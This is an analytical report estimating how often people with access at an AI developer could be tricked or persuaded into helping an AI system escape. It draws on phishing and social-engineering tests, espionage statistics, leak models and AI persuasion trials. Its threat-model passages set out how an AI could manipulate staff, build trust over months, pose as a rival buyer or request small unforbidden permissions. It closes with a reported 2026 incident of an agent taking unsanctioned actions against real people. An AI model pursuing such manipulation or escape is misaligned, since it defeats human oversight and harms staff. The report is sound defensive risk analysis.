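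Of the people counted as unwarned, 12 of 26 ran the program. Only 1 of 11 did so a week after receiving a warning leaflet, but 6 of 11 did so after two weeks. The warning seems to have worked for a week and then stopped working, though the one-week result depends on just 11 people. The researchers also counted people as unwarned if they said after the call that they didn't remember the leaflet, and those who did remember it may have been more careful anyway.

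The same group sent strangers to employees' offices to ask for their keys. Each visitor described a problem, offered a solution and then asked for the office key, and 58.6% of employees handed it over (*Physical location of smart key activators*). Many gave up their whole bunch of keys, including those to their home and car, according to the University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017). In one round with 118 employees, 62.5% of those who had not been warned gave up their keys, compared with 37.0% of those who had. A visitor's claim to have authority made no significant difference.

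CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, an overview of the Twente experiments, notes that social-engineering schemes look like obvious scams to an outsider and that nobody expects to fall for one. If a developer estimated p by asking its staff what they would do, the estimate would therefore probably be too low.

The Twente experiments also tested email, telephone and face-to-face requests within one workforce. Of almost 600 employees who got a phishing email, 19.3% responded to a generic version and 28.9% to one that used their name. Of all those telephoned, including people who had been warned, 40% complied, and in person 59% did. The channel can't explain all of this increase, because the emails asked for personal details, the callers asked people to run a program and the visitors asked for a key.

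The table compares the tests. Its last column gives 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true rates that are plausible given each result if the people tested were a random sample.

| Test | Request | Complied | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS by phone, 2001 | Change password | 71 of 100 | 61–79% |
| IRS by phone, 2004 | Change password | 35 of 100 | 26–45% |
| IRS by phone, 2007 | Change password | 61 of 102 | 50–69% |
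| Twente by phone, no warning | Run a program | 12 of 26 | 29–65% |
| Twente by phone, warned a week before | Run a program | 1 of 11 | 2–38% |
| Twente by phone, warned two weeks before | Run a program | 6 of 11 | 28–79% |
| CISA tailored emails, 2022 | Run a file | 2 of 7 | 8–64% |
| CISA tailored emails, later test | Run a file | 1 of 13 | 1–33% |

### Dropped USB drives

Many of the people who complied were trying to be helpful. Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*, found the same motive in an experiment with no caller. They left 297 USB drives around a University of Illinois campus. People took 290 of them and opened files on 135, so they reported a success rate between 45% and 98%. But finders returned 36 drives that nobody had connected to a computer, so the upper figure should be about 86%.

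Both figures are based on drives, and nobody knows how many people walked past one, so neither is a compliance rate. The experiment is more useful as evidence about motives. Of 62 people who answered a survey, 68% said they had wanted to return the drive. Curiosity also played a part, since nearly half of the people who opened files on the drives with personal contents went first to holiday photos, although a CV on the same drive was more likely to contain the owner's details. The respondents knew about as much about computers as other people at the university. One boasted of having "sacrificed a university computer", which supports the suspicion that some people take risks with their employer's equipment that they wouldn't take with their own.

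### Success per person and success per organisation

A security firm that advertises an 80% success rate could mean that 80% of the people it approached complied, or that somebody complied at 80% of its clients. The second figure says little about p unless the firm also reveals how many people it tried. Turning the basic formula around gives the value of p that would produce an 80% rate per organisation:

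| People tried at each organisation | Compliance rate that gives 80% of organisations |
|---|---|
| 5 | 28% |
| 15 | 10% |
| 50 | 3.2% |
| 500 | 0.3% |

CISA's *Phishing Infographic* (2022) reports that in the agency's own assessments, about 1 in 10 emails succeeded and 8 in 10 organisations had at least one victim. These figures allow a rough check of the formula. With p at 10%, it predicts the observed 80% if each organisation received about 15 emails. CISA doesn't say how many each received. If the number was closer to 100, the formula predicts a victim at practically every organisation, far more than the 80% observed.

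Differences between organisations could explain such a shortfall. Suppose that a fifth of them have mail filters that stop everything, and the rest have a compliance rate of 12.5%. The average is still 10%, but no more than 80% of organisations will have a victim, however many emails the testers send. Such differences lower the share of organisations with a victim because the failures cluster in some of them, whereas differences between people inside one organisation raise the chance that somebody there helps, as discussed under the four assumptions behind the formula. An AI developer that applies an industry-wide average to itself could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate its own risk.

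Published figures often confuse the rate per email with the rate per person. KnowBe4's *CISA phishing infographic contains a lot of good information*, a blog post from a company that sells phishing training, reports CISA's figure of one in ten emails as one in ten people. The two rates differ whenever people get more than one email. At the logistics and finance company that Lain and colleagues studied, the rate per person over eight emails was about six times the rate per email.

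CISA's own wording can mislead too. The infographic says that 84% of employees took the bait within ten minutes, which can't be true if only one email in ten worked. The figure is presumably 84% of those who took the bait. Similarly, a chart from CISA (2024) lists "technique success rates", with 26.3% for emails containing a harmful link. But the percentages add up to 100, and CISA's *Fiscal Year 2023 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments* (2024) describes them as shares of successful attempts. So about a quarter of the successes came from such emails, and the chart doesn't show how often such emails failed.

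### How far to trust the rates

Publication bias probably pushes these rates up, since a test in which nearly everyone refuses is less interesting to report. The USB experiments show how large the effect might be. Tischer and colleagues compared their 45% with three earlier anecdotal reports of 59%, 68% and 75%. Two tests that were more systematic had found 37% and 17%. The IRS results are less prone to this bias because TIGTA published the best of its three results as well as the two bad ones.

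Another weakness is how participants were chosen. TIGTA's auditors picked their 2004 sample by judgement from about 68,000 employees and left out the IT and security departments. In 2007 the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee nevertheless extrapolated from the 60% rate to an estimate of almost 60,000 susceptible employees and contractors, in *Baucus Concerned With Computer Security Violations at IRS*. At Twente, the telephone test excluded professors, secretaries and support staff to avoid disrupting their work. The participants were working researchers, who may be the people in this evidence most like an AI company's staff, and almost half of those who hadn't been warned ran a stranger's program.

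For ethical reasons, testers keep their requests harmless. Asking for consent beforehand would put people on guard, so testers deceive them briefly and explain afterwards. Tischer and colleagues had approval from an ethics board, and their files ran no code on anyone's computer. No tester in these studies offered a serious bribe, threatened anyone or spent a year befriending a target, and most were strangers to the people they called or visited. People may therefore agree less often than these tests suggest when a request has grave consequences, and more often when it comes from a trusted colleague.

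### When the request is plainly forbidden

People presumably comply less often as a request becomes more obviously wrong, but none of these experiments tested this by changing only the request and keeping the caller and the story the same. The best evidence is indirect and comes from the IRS, where a written rule clearly didn't bring p close to zero.

It isn't clear how many of those employees thought they were breaking the rule. FCW's *IRS employees fall for faux password scam* (2007) reports that staff didn't think changing a password counted as disclosing it. But some employees in the 2004 test admitted afterwards that they had known they weren't supposed to share a password. TIGTA didn't count how many, so the share of people who knowingly broke the rule was above zero and no higher than 35%.

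Even that was a minor violation by an AI developer's standards. If a system asked an engineer to copy the weights to an outside server, the engineer would be much less likely to mistake the request for routine work. Far fewer than 10% of engineers would probably agree, but we can't tell from these tests whether the rate would be 1% or 0.001%.

A manipulator can avoid making a forbidden request by asking for something else that achieves the same end. The IRS callers didn't need anyone to reveal a password, because getting people to adopt a new one that the callers knew gave the same access. An AI system could likewise ask for a permission that nobody has thought to forbid. A rule against releasing the weights helps most if staff can recognise each smaller step that would lead to their release.

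### A range for a tailored, interactive attempt

For a quick request that looks permitted, in a live conversation or a tailored exchange of messages, a reasonable range for p is 10% to 60% per person reached, with a middle value of about 30%.

The low end is close to the 9% of Twente researchers who complied a week after a warning, and to the 15% in CISA's two tests. The high end matches the 2007 IRS result and the rate at which unwarned employees gave up their keys. The range excludes the 71% from 2001 because both later tests of the same agency found lower rates. The middle value is a judgement, set between CISA's 15% and the 46% of unwarned Twente researchers who complied. It gives no extra weight to the more striking results, which are more likely to be published.

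If each person who can release the system has a 30% chance of being talked into it, two such people are enough for a 51% chance that at least one does. If the rate is 10%, it takes seven people to pass 50%. These rates no longer apply if staff recognise the request as forbidden, because anyone who agrees is then helping knowingly.

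## Rates of helping knowingly: insider cases

Social-engineering tests stop short of serious bribes and threats, so the evidence on knowing help comes from people who really did betray an employer or a government. Dividing the known cases by the person-years of access gives a first rate, which then needs a correction for cases that nobody found:

rate = known cases ÷ (person-years of access × share of cases found)

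The cases and the person-years must come from the same group of people, which is harder to arrange than it sounds.

### Americans caught spying

The longest record is a database of US citizens who spied, which is kept by PERSEREC, a Defense Department centre that studies personnel security. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyses the 209 people in it. Courts had convicted most of them. The others include people who defected, killed themselves before trial or received immunity.

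A rate for people with access should use only the 138 of the 209 who held a security clearance when they began spying. Of the rest, 62 held no clearance and the status of nine is unknown. Of those without a clearance, 21 relied on an accomplice who had access and 16 passed only unclassified information. Of the 138 with a clearance, 37 began spying in 1990 or later.

The number of Americans with clearances is uncertain. Nobody had produced a comprehensive count before 2010, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*. Government auditors estimated 3.2 million for 1993, and the official figure for 2012 was 4.9 million. The Federation's *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* gives a peak of 5.1 million in 2013 and 4.2 million in 2015. If an average of 4 million people held clearances from 1990 to 2015, the total is 104 million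 person-years, with about one known spy per 2.8 million person-years.

Many of those people had a clearance but weren't using it. The *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, separates people who are eligible for classified information from people who are "in access". ClearanceJobs (2021), a trade publication, reports that 4.2 million people were eligible that year and 2.9 million were in access. The table shows the rate for people in access only, and for two other groups.

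| Group | Known spies | Person-years (rough) | One known spy per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a clearance, 1990–2015 | 37 | 104 million | 2.8 million person-years |
| Only those in access, 1990–2015 | 37 | 72 million | 1.9 million |
| Top Secret clearances, 1990–2015 | 26 | 35 million | 1.4 million |
| Everyone with a clearance, 1980s | 50 | 40 million | 0.8 million |

The Top Secret row is based on the assumption that the number of people who held such clearances in late 2015, 1.36 million, was typical of the whole period. If so, people with Top Secret clearances made up about a third of the cleared workforce but 70% of the spies. They may have been more tempted because they had more to sell, or investigators may have watched them more closely.

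The row for the 1980s is the least certain because the workforce of 4 million is a guess. But even with 5 million, the rate would be nearly three times the rate since 1990. Herbig attributes the surge to young enlisted men who wanted money and were mostly bad at spying. Investigators intercepted 29 of the decade's 74 spies before they had passed anything on. So the rate depends a good deal on who has access and what is happening in the world. A figure from the US government may not apply to a company whose engineers are well paid and vetted less strictly.

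A list of cleared staff also leaves out people like Randy Jeffries, a messenger at a Washington stenography firm who had no clearance. His work included tearing up classified transcripts, and in 1985 he took a stack of them home and offered them to the Soviets. The proportion of spies without a clearance rose from 18% of those who began before 1980 to 43% of those who began since 1990. At an AI developer, the person who disposes of old disks might pose a similar risk.

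### Cases that nobody found

Herbig has no doubt that there are more spies than the public record contains. No one can tell from the known cases what share of all spies investigators eventually find. If they find half, the true rate is twice the known rate, and if they find one in ten, it is ten times the known rate.

Espionage cases show how long a spy can go unnoticed. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, and the public learned of her espionage in 2013. Walter Kendall Myers, who became a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for 30 years. Of the people who began spying before 1980, 37% continued for five years or more.

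Delays in detection make recent figures too low. Only 18% of spies who began since 1990 lasted five years, a drop Herbig calls heartening. Part of that drop may not be real, because a careful spy who started in 2008 could still have been spying undetected when the data ended in 2015.

A smaller correction goes the other way, because investigators intercepted 19 of the 67 spies who began since 1990 before they passed on any information. A helper stopped that early would be of no use to an AI system.

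The definition of a spy can affect the count as much as the hidden cases do. The Cato Institute, a US think tank, counted 1,485 people who conducted state or commercial espionage on US soil from 1990 to 2019, about 22 times as many as Herbig lists from 1990 to 2015. Spying on private companies is closer to the problem an AI developer faces, but nobody knows how many people had access to all those companies' secrets, so the Cato count can't be turned into a rate.

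### Volunteers, recruits and disguised recruiters

Most people with clearances probably never hear from a foreign recruiter, so a rate per person-year doesn't measure how often people agree when a recruiter asks. Of the 66 spies since 1990 whose start Herbig could classify, 39 volunteered and 27 were recruited. If the proportion is the same among the 37 with clearances, about 15 were recruited, or one per 7 million person-years.

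Suppose, for illustration, that recruiters seriously approach one cleared person in a thousand each year. Then about one approach in 7,000 succeeds, which is a thousand times the rate per person-year. The rate per approach is more useful for assessing the risk from an AI system that talks to the whole staff. Intelligence services may have records of failed approaches, but they don't publish them.

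Money was a motive for 28% of the people who began spying since 1990, down from 45% in the 1980s. Of those whose payment is known, about two thirds received nothing. Friends or relatives, not intelligence officers, brought in 11 of the 27 recruits. High salaries therefore protect an AI developer against only some attempts to recruit its staff.

Benjamin Bishop's case shows how gradual recruitment can be. Bishop, a 59-year-old defence contractor in Hawaii with a Top Secret clearance, met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a conference in 2011, and they began an affair. She asked him for help with her research. He took classified documents home to check his answers, and eventually sent her classified information by email. He also disguised her name on the forms where he had to declare foreign contacts, so he knew at least that he was breaking the rules. The press called it a honey trap,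 though prosecutors never charged her. An AI system that spends months helping an engineer with research could build trust in a similar way, with or without romance.

In its study of how attackers might steal model weights, RAND observed that recruiters can hide who they are and what they want. The FBI's sting operations show how well this works. Brian Orr, who had worked on the US Air Force's satellite control network, sold two thumb drives of data for $5,000 to an undercover agent he believed represented China. Jeffries made his offer to FBI agents posing as Soviets, and an agent posing as a Cuban approached the Myerses. All of them knew they were betraying a trust, but they were wrong about who they were dealing with.

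An AI system could also pose as a rival company or a foreign government. An engineer who would refuse to free an AI system might still sell its weights to a competitor, and the system would get out either way. The relevant rate is therefore how often people with access would accept *any* offer that gets the weights out, which must be higher than how often they would knowingly side with an AI.

### Removal from nuclear duty

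The US military's Personnel Reliability Program, which screens and then monitors people who work with nuclear weapons, gives much higher figures. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, it covered roughly 100,000 people, and the military removed about 3% to 5% of them each year. At 4%, that is one removal per 25 person-years, more than 100,000 times the known espionage rate.

Hardly any of the people commanders removed had betrayed anyone. Commanders removed people for drinking, drug use, illness, negligence, trouble with the law or a poor attitude, and they were supposed to act on doubts without waiting for harm. The 4% removal rate is also not an upper limit on betrayal, since a disloyal person who is sober and punctual can keep the job for years. All 138 of the cleared spies Herbig studied had passed some kind of screening.

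The figure is more useful as a measure of how fast screening goes out of date. If 100 permission holders all met a comparable standard today, about four would stop meeting it within a year, and about 18 within five years. Someone with a drinking problem or a new debt won't necessarily help an AI system escape, but they would be a good first target for a manipulator.

### Leaks of shared secrets

Spies are a reasonable model for recruited help. Whistle-blowers, who act on conscience, are a better one for persuaded help.

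Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled how the chance of a leak grows with the number of people who know a secret. His aim was to show that enormous conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, would have come to light long ago. His formula has two steps:

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

L = 1 − exp(−φt)

Here N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is each person's chance of exposing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that at least one of them exposes the secret in a year is φ, and L is the chance that it is exposed within t years. Any leak by an insider counts as exposure.

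For groups of a few thousand or fewer, this gives nearly the same probabilities as the rare-event formula, with p as the yearly rate. For huge groups it gives lower ones, because φ can't exceed 1, so the expected number of leaks never exceeds one a year, however many people know. Grimes calculated that a Moon hoax involving all 411,000 people at NASA would have had a 95% chance of exposure after 3.7 years. The rare-event formula gives 1.8 years.

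To estimate p, Grimes took three secrets that insiders had exposed, assumed that the chance of exposure had reached 50% by the time each came out, and solved for p.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Fitted p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, mass internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 1 in 244,000 |
| Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 1 in 238,000 |
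| Unsound forensic work at the FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 1 in 4,100 |

Grimes used the lowest rate for his main results, to favour the conspirators. At that rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5% chance of exposure. At the FBI rate, the limit would be 42 people.

A comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), pointed out that the model was wrong whenever the number of conspirators changed over time. In some of its curves, the chance that a secret had already come out fell over time, which is impossible. Grimes acknowledged the error and published a *Correction* (2016). His results for groups of constant size, which include the fitted rates, didn't change.

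The objections to the data are more serious. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, noted that 30,000 was the NSA's entire workforce, "from director down to janitor", and that the number who knew about PRISM might have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew, the fitted rate rises a hundredfold, to about 1 in 2,400. Robbins also questioned whether a person's chance of talking stays the same over the years. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, restated the corrected model and still assumed that it does.

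The most thorough criticism comes from Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* Grimes fitted his model only to secrets that came out, and nobody knows how many never did, so his method could overestimate p. Grimes conceded this possibility but thought his generous headcounts more than made up for it. Hagen also argues that the three cases are too different to yield a typical rate, and that Edward Snowden's disclosure of PRISM took such unusual skill and sacrifice that it is a poor guide to what other people would do. He cites another philosopher, Dentith, who objected that none of the three whistle-blowers had been part of the conspiracy he exposed.

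Hagen's remaining objection is that a leak often fails to expose anything. Mark Klein, Thomas Drake and William Binney all revealed parts of the NSA's surveillance before Snowden did, but little happened because they lacked his proof. This weakens Grimes's case against conspiracy theories, but it makes the risk of escape look worse. A whistle-blower has to convince the public, whereas someone who releases an AI system doesn't have to convince anyone. If everyone who acted is counted, Klein, Drake and Binney would all be included, and Grimes's rate for the NSA would be too low.

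The critics are right that three cases with guessed headcounts can't establish a general rate. The formula still holds for groups of constant size, and the fitted rates are still useful as a rough range, mainly because there is so little other data on people who act on conscience.

### Cases at AI companies

Few insider cases at AI companies are public, and none of the three best known quite matches letting an AI system escape.

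Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while he was secretly involved with technology companies in China. He did not take model weights. A San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Prosecutors said that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while he was in China, so that he would seem to be at work. An insider can thus get help from people who know nothing about the scheme.

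In January 2024, someone posted the weights of a model by the French developer Mistral on a public website. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The model was old and the harm was slight. But because the leaker was not on Mistral's staff, a rate based on the company's own headcount would either omit this case or divide it by the wrong number of people.

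In the newest case, which is still undecided, prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, in October 2026 with planting a device to record conversations. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the company found the recorder on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television in the conference room. The complaint alleges that cameras had recorded him near the room about six times that month, although he was not authorized to use it. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that executives often discussed confidential plans there and that, according to the FBI, he got into the room again on 5 October, after the company had found the device. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

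A judge first ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), but on 24 November allowed his release on a $1 million bond. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft. The prosecutors objected that their investigation wasn't over.

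These cases show that AI companies have the ordinary problems of any organisation with valuable secrets, but we can estimate only a very rough rate from them. There is no well-known case of a leading developer's employee knowingly releasing weights. With zero cases, by a standard rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate is about 3 divided by the number of person-years. If 1,000 people across the industry had been able to copy weights for four years (an invented figure, since the companies don't publish one), the rate could be anything from zero to about 1 in 1,300 per person per year.

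A single case would barely help to estimate the rate, because the plausible range would still run from a fortieth of the simple estimate to more than five times it. Companies also have good reasons to handle such incidents quietly, so some cases may never become public.

### What an assumed rate implies

If the rate were, for example, 1 in 100,000 per person-year and 500 people had access for five years (2,500 person-years), the rare-event formula would give a 2.5% chance that at least one of them knowingly helps the system escape. Over the same five years, the chance would be 0.25% with 50 people and 22% with 5,000.

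The assumed rate is about 28 times the rate of known espionage among cleared Americans since 1990. It would be accurate for that group if investigators had found only one in 28 of the spies. The next table applies the other rates to the same 500 people over five years.

| Basis for the rate | Rate per person-year | Chance of at least one act |
|---|---|---|
| Known spies with clearances since 1990 | 1 in 2.8 million | 0.09% |
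| Grimes's lowest fitted rate | 1 in 244,000 | 1.0% |
| Assumed rate | 1 in 100,000 | 2.5% |
| Grimes's highest fitted rate | 1 in 4,100 | 46% |

A defensible estimate is that between 1 in a million and 1 in 4,000 people with access knowingly help in a given year. The low end allows for roughly two undiscovered spies for each known one, and the high end comes from the FBI laboratory. The range is wide because the number of undiscovered cases and the number of people who really had access are both uncertain. These rates come from workplaces where hardly anyone was asking for help, so they may be too low for a workplace where an AI system asks everybody.

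Even the top of this range is far below the rates for unwitting help, which were about 5% for a routine-looking message and 30% for a live conversation. The 5% phishing rate is 5,000 times the assumed rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, and it applies to a single attempt, which a manipulator could repeat many times in a year.

This gap matters more than any plausible error in the headcount. If each of the 500 people could release the system by carrying out one routine-looking request, and each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, somebody would almost certainly comply. With only 50 people, the chance would still be 92%, compared with 0.25% over five years if only knowing help could release the system. So before counting the people who hold a permission, a developer needs to work out whether someone who has been deceived could use it to let the system out, or only someone who understands what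 they are doing.

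## Adjusting the rates for an AI manipulator

The rates so far come from human manipulators, mostly strangers who tried once, and from insiders whom hardly anyone had approached. An AI system that works with a company's staff could write a different message to each person, hold hundreds of conversations at once, wait months for a good moment, and make its request as a colleague. The simplest way to allow for this is a *multiplier*, which is the compliance rate an AI system achieves divided by the rate for a human who makes a comparable request.

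The requests have to be comparable because the 30% rate for live conversation already includes callers who tailored their story to the target and answered questions. Multiplying that rate by the advantage of a tailored email over spam would count the tailoring twice. An AI's ability to hold many conversations at once shouldn't go into the multiplier either. That ability raises the number of people approached and the number of attempts on each, and the basic formula counts both separately from p.

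### AI-written phishing emails

Spear phishing is phishing tailored to its target. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 101 volunteers, mostly from universities, to four groups. An adapted spam email got 12% of its group to click, and an email written by human experts got 54%. An AI tool that researched each person online and wrote to them without human help also got 54%, and 56% with some human correction.

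AI's click rate was therefore 4.5 times that of spam, but no higher than the experts'. Each group had about 25 people, so the true ratio to spam could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 14, and the ratio to the experts from 0.6 to 1.7.

The experts had written one email for their whole group, offering a research collaboration. The AI tool could refer to a person's latest projects and collaborators, and its research was accurate and useful for 88% of targets. Since both approaches worked equally well, a good guess about what a group wants may be as useful as detailed information about each person in it. AI mainly changes the cost of phishing. Heiding and colleagues calculate that automation can make it up to 50 times as profitable when there are many targets. An AI system inside a company could give every employee the attention that a human attacker would reserve for a few.

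The volunteers had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, so they were probably more likely to click than busy employees. This affects all four groups, so the ratios between them are more trustworthy than the 54% figure.

Newer experiments can't be used to update these ratios because they record what people say about emails instead of how they act on them. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group rated emails that a language model had written from public social media data, and a comparison group rated ordinary phishing emails. The language model's emails scored slightly higher for realism, and participants were less suspicious of emails that seemed more personal. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) added workplace details to AI-written emails in four steps and asked people what they would do with each email, but the participants knew that the emails were part of a survey.

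### Persuasion in conversation

Several controlled trials compare AI with people who had an incentive to persuade. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid 888 people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. Some took it alone, and the others chatted with a persuader, either another participant who earned money for success or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

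When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, people followed Claude's advice on 45.7% of questions and a human's on 35.4%, a ratio of 1.3. But people who took the quiz alone also got about 30% of the questions wrong. Compared with them, Claude's deception lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points and human deception by 7.8, a ratio of 1.9. The lower ratio is the better guide for adjusting the rates if some staff would have carried out a request without being persuaded, and the higher one is better if nobody would.

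The result depends on the model. DeepSeek v3, which Liu and colleagues tested later, was no more persuasive overall than the human participants, though it was slightly better at deceiving. Tailoring arguments to the listener may also matter. In a 900-person debate experiment that Salvi and colleagues published in 2025, GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than human opponents only when it knew basic facts about the person it was debating, such as age and political leaning.

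The largest comparison used much stronger human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), analysed 18,978 text conversations. In the first three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader and rated it again. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table gives the change in agreement relative to that group, in percentage points. Each AI figure is the human result plus the AI's published lead.

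| Human persuaders | Change by humans | Change by AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 12.9 | 2.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 12.8 | 1.8 |
| Professional charity canvassers | 6.9 | 12.8 | 1.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 12.9 | 1.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 13.8 | 1.4 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far people changed their minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. An engineer who asks why a script needs network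 access might get a dozen technical reasons within a second and need an afternoon to check them.

These are the results most favourable to AI. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled a small number of earlier studies and concluded that language models can match human persuaders, but that their success depends heavily on the setup. Models have improved since then, but a multiplier of ten for conversation would be much larger than anything these trials found.

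### From opinions to actions

An engineer can come to agree with an AI system without doing anything for it, and the size of a change in opinion is a poor guide to what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults about real petitions for about seven minutes on average. To sign, people had to give their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a neutral chat.

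The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions did not get the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change people's views, but it was the worst of eight strategies for getting them to sign. The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who had disagreed, but produced signatures mostly among people already sympathetic. An AI system that wanted to persuade someone to help it would therefore do better to find staff who already partly agree with it, for instance about the moral standing of AI, than to convert its opponents. A longer access list is likely to include more such people.

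The comparison with professional canvassers also measured an action. In the fourth experiment in that series, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3% of the bonus and canvassers raised it by 6.6%, so Hackenburg and colleagues say AI was more than three times as effective. But p measures how many people comply, regardless of how much they give. The share who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with AI than with canvassers, and the rest of the gap came from larger gifts.

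The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, AI's influence on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading would hinder a manipulator that gets one conversation with each person, but it would be less of a problem for a system that talks to the same engineers every day and can make its request while they still agree with it.

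Signing a petition or giving away part of £1 is legal and respectable, and people lose little by doing it. An engineer who released an AI system could lose their career and perhaps go to prison, and no trial has tested a comparable request. These experiments support a modest multiplier for requests that look harmless, but they provide very little evidence about how much an AI could raise the rate at which people knowingly help it escape.

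### Trust that builds over time

The participants in most of these trials had just met the persuader. Only *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studied a longer relationship. It concerns scams in which a criminal spends weeks building a romantic attachment before asking for money. Participants exchanged messages with partners for seven days without knowing that one was an AI agent. They trusted the AI partner more, and 46% did a task it asked for, compared with 18% for human partners, a ratio of 2.6. However, the AI passed as human, so we can't tell from this experiment how far staff would trust a system they know to be an AI.

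Repeated contact can also work against a manipulator. In the quiz experiment, Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the tenth. Once people had confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong answers, their overall compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. People who had confidently rejected a human persuader's wrong answer complied about as often as before.

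That is encouraging, but quiz takers often knew the right answer, and Claude argued for a wrong one about half the time. An AI system at work could be honest and useful for months and lie only about the request that matters. Staff would have no earlier lie to catch and might discover that one too late.

### People who side with an AI system unprompted

Some people have sided with an AI system that nobody designed to recruit them. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer testing the company's LaMDA chatbot for discriminatory language, became convinced that it was sentient. He found it a lawyer and published conversations with it, and Google dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules. He did not copy the model. The Washington Post reported that he had also told a mailing list of about 200 colleagues that LaMDA was sentient, and that nobody replied.

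Attachment is more common among customers. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model known for its warmth, as the default in ChatGPT. Users campaigned to get it back, some grieving as if they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. When OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026, amid new protests, the company said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was several hundred thousand people.

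Neither case shows how often an AI system could persuade someone to help it. Lemoine broke his employer's rules for the sake of an AI system, but we don't know how many people had worked with LaMDA as closely as he had. The GPT-4o campaigners broke no rules. Both cases do show that people can act out of sympathy for an AI system, a motive absent from the Cold War espionage records. Rates drawn from those records could therefore be too low for an AI company, whose staff are more likely than most people to think about whether AI systems can suffer.

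### The AI-box games

In 2002, long before these experiments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, began using role-play to test whether an AI could persuade someone to release it. He played an AI confined to a text terminal, and another person played a gatekeeper who could let it out. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours but could win simply by refusing. The AI player could not offer real-world rewards.

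Yudkowsky reported that both gatekeepers let him out in 2002. He later played three more games for larger sums of money, winning the first and losing the other two. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, three wins in five games would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 23% to 88%. But they were volunteers, and the early ones were sure that no AI could persuade them. Yudkowsky kept the transcripts private, so nobody else can judge which arguments worked or whether they would work outside a game.

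The results of the games shouldn't be used to estimate p, because a gatekeeper who says "you're out" in a game hasn't released anything. The games are best treated as history. They were an early response to people who said they would just refuse to let an AI out, and they led others to play.

### The incident of July 2026

An AI agent pressured a real permission holder in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which seven models tried, over 122 runs, to break into a simulated computer network. The testers had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off filters that normally block cyberattacks. In 10 runs, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms this count.

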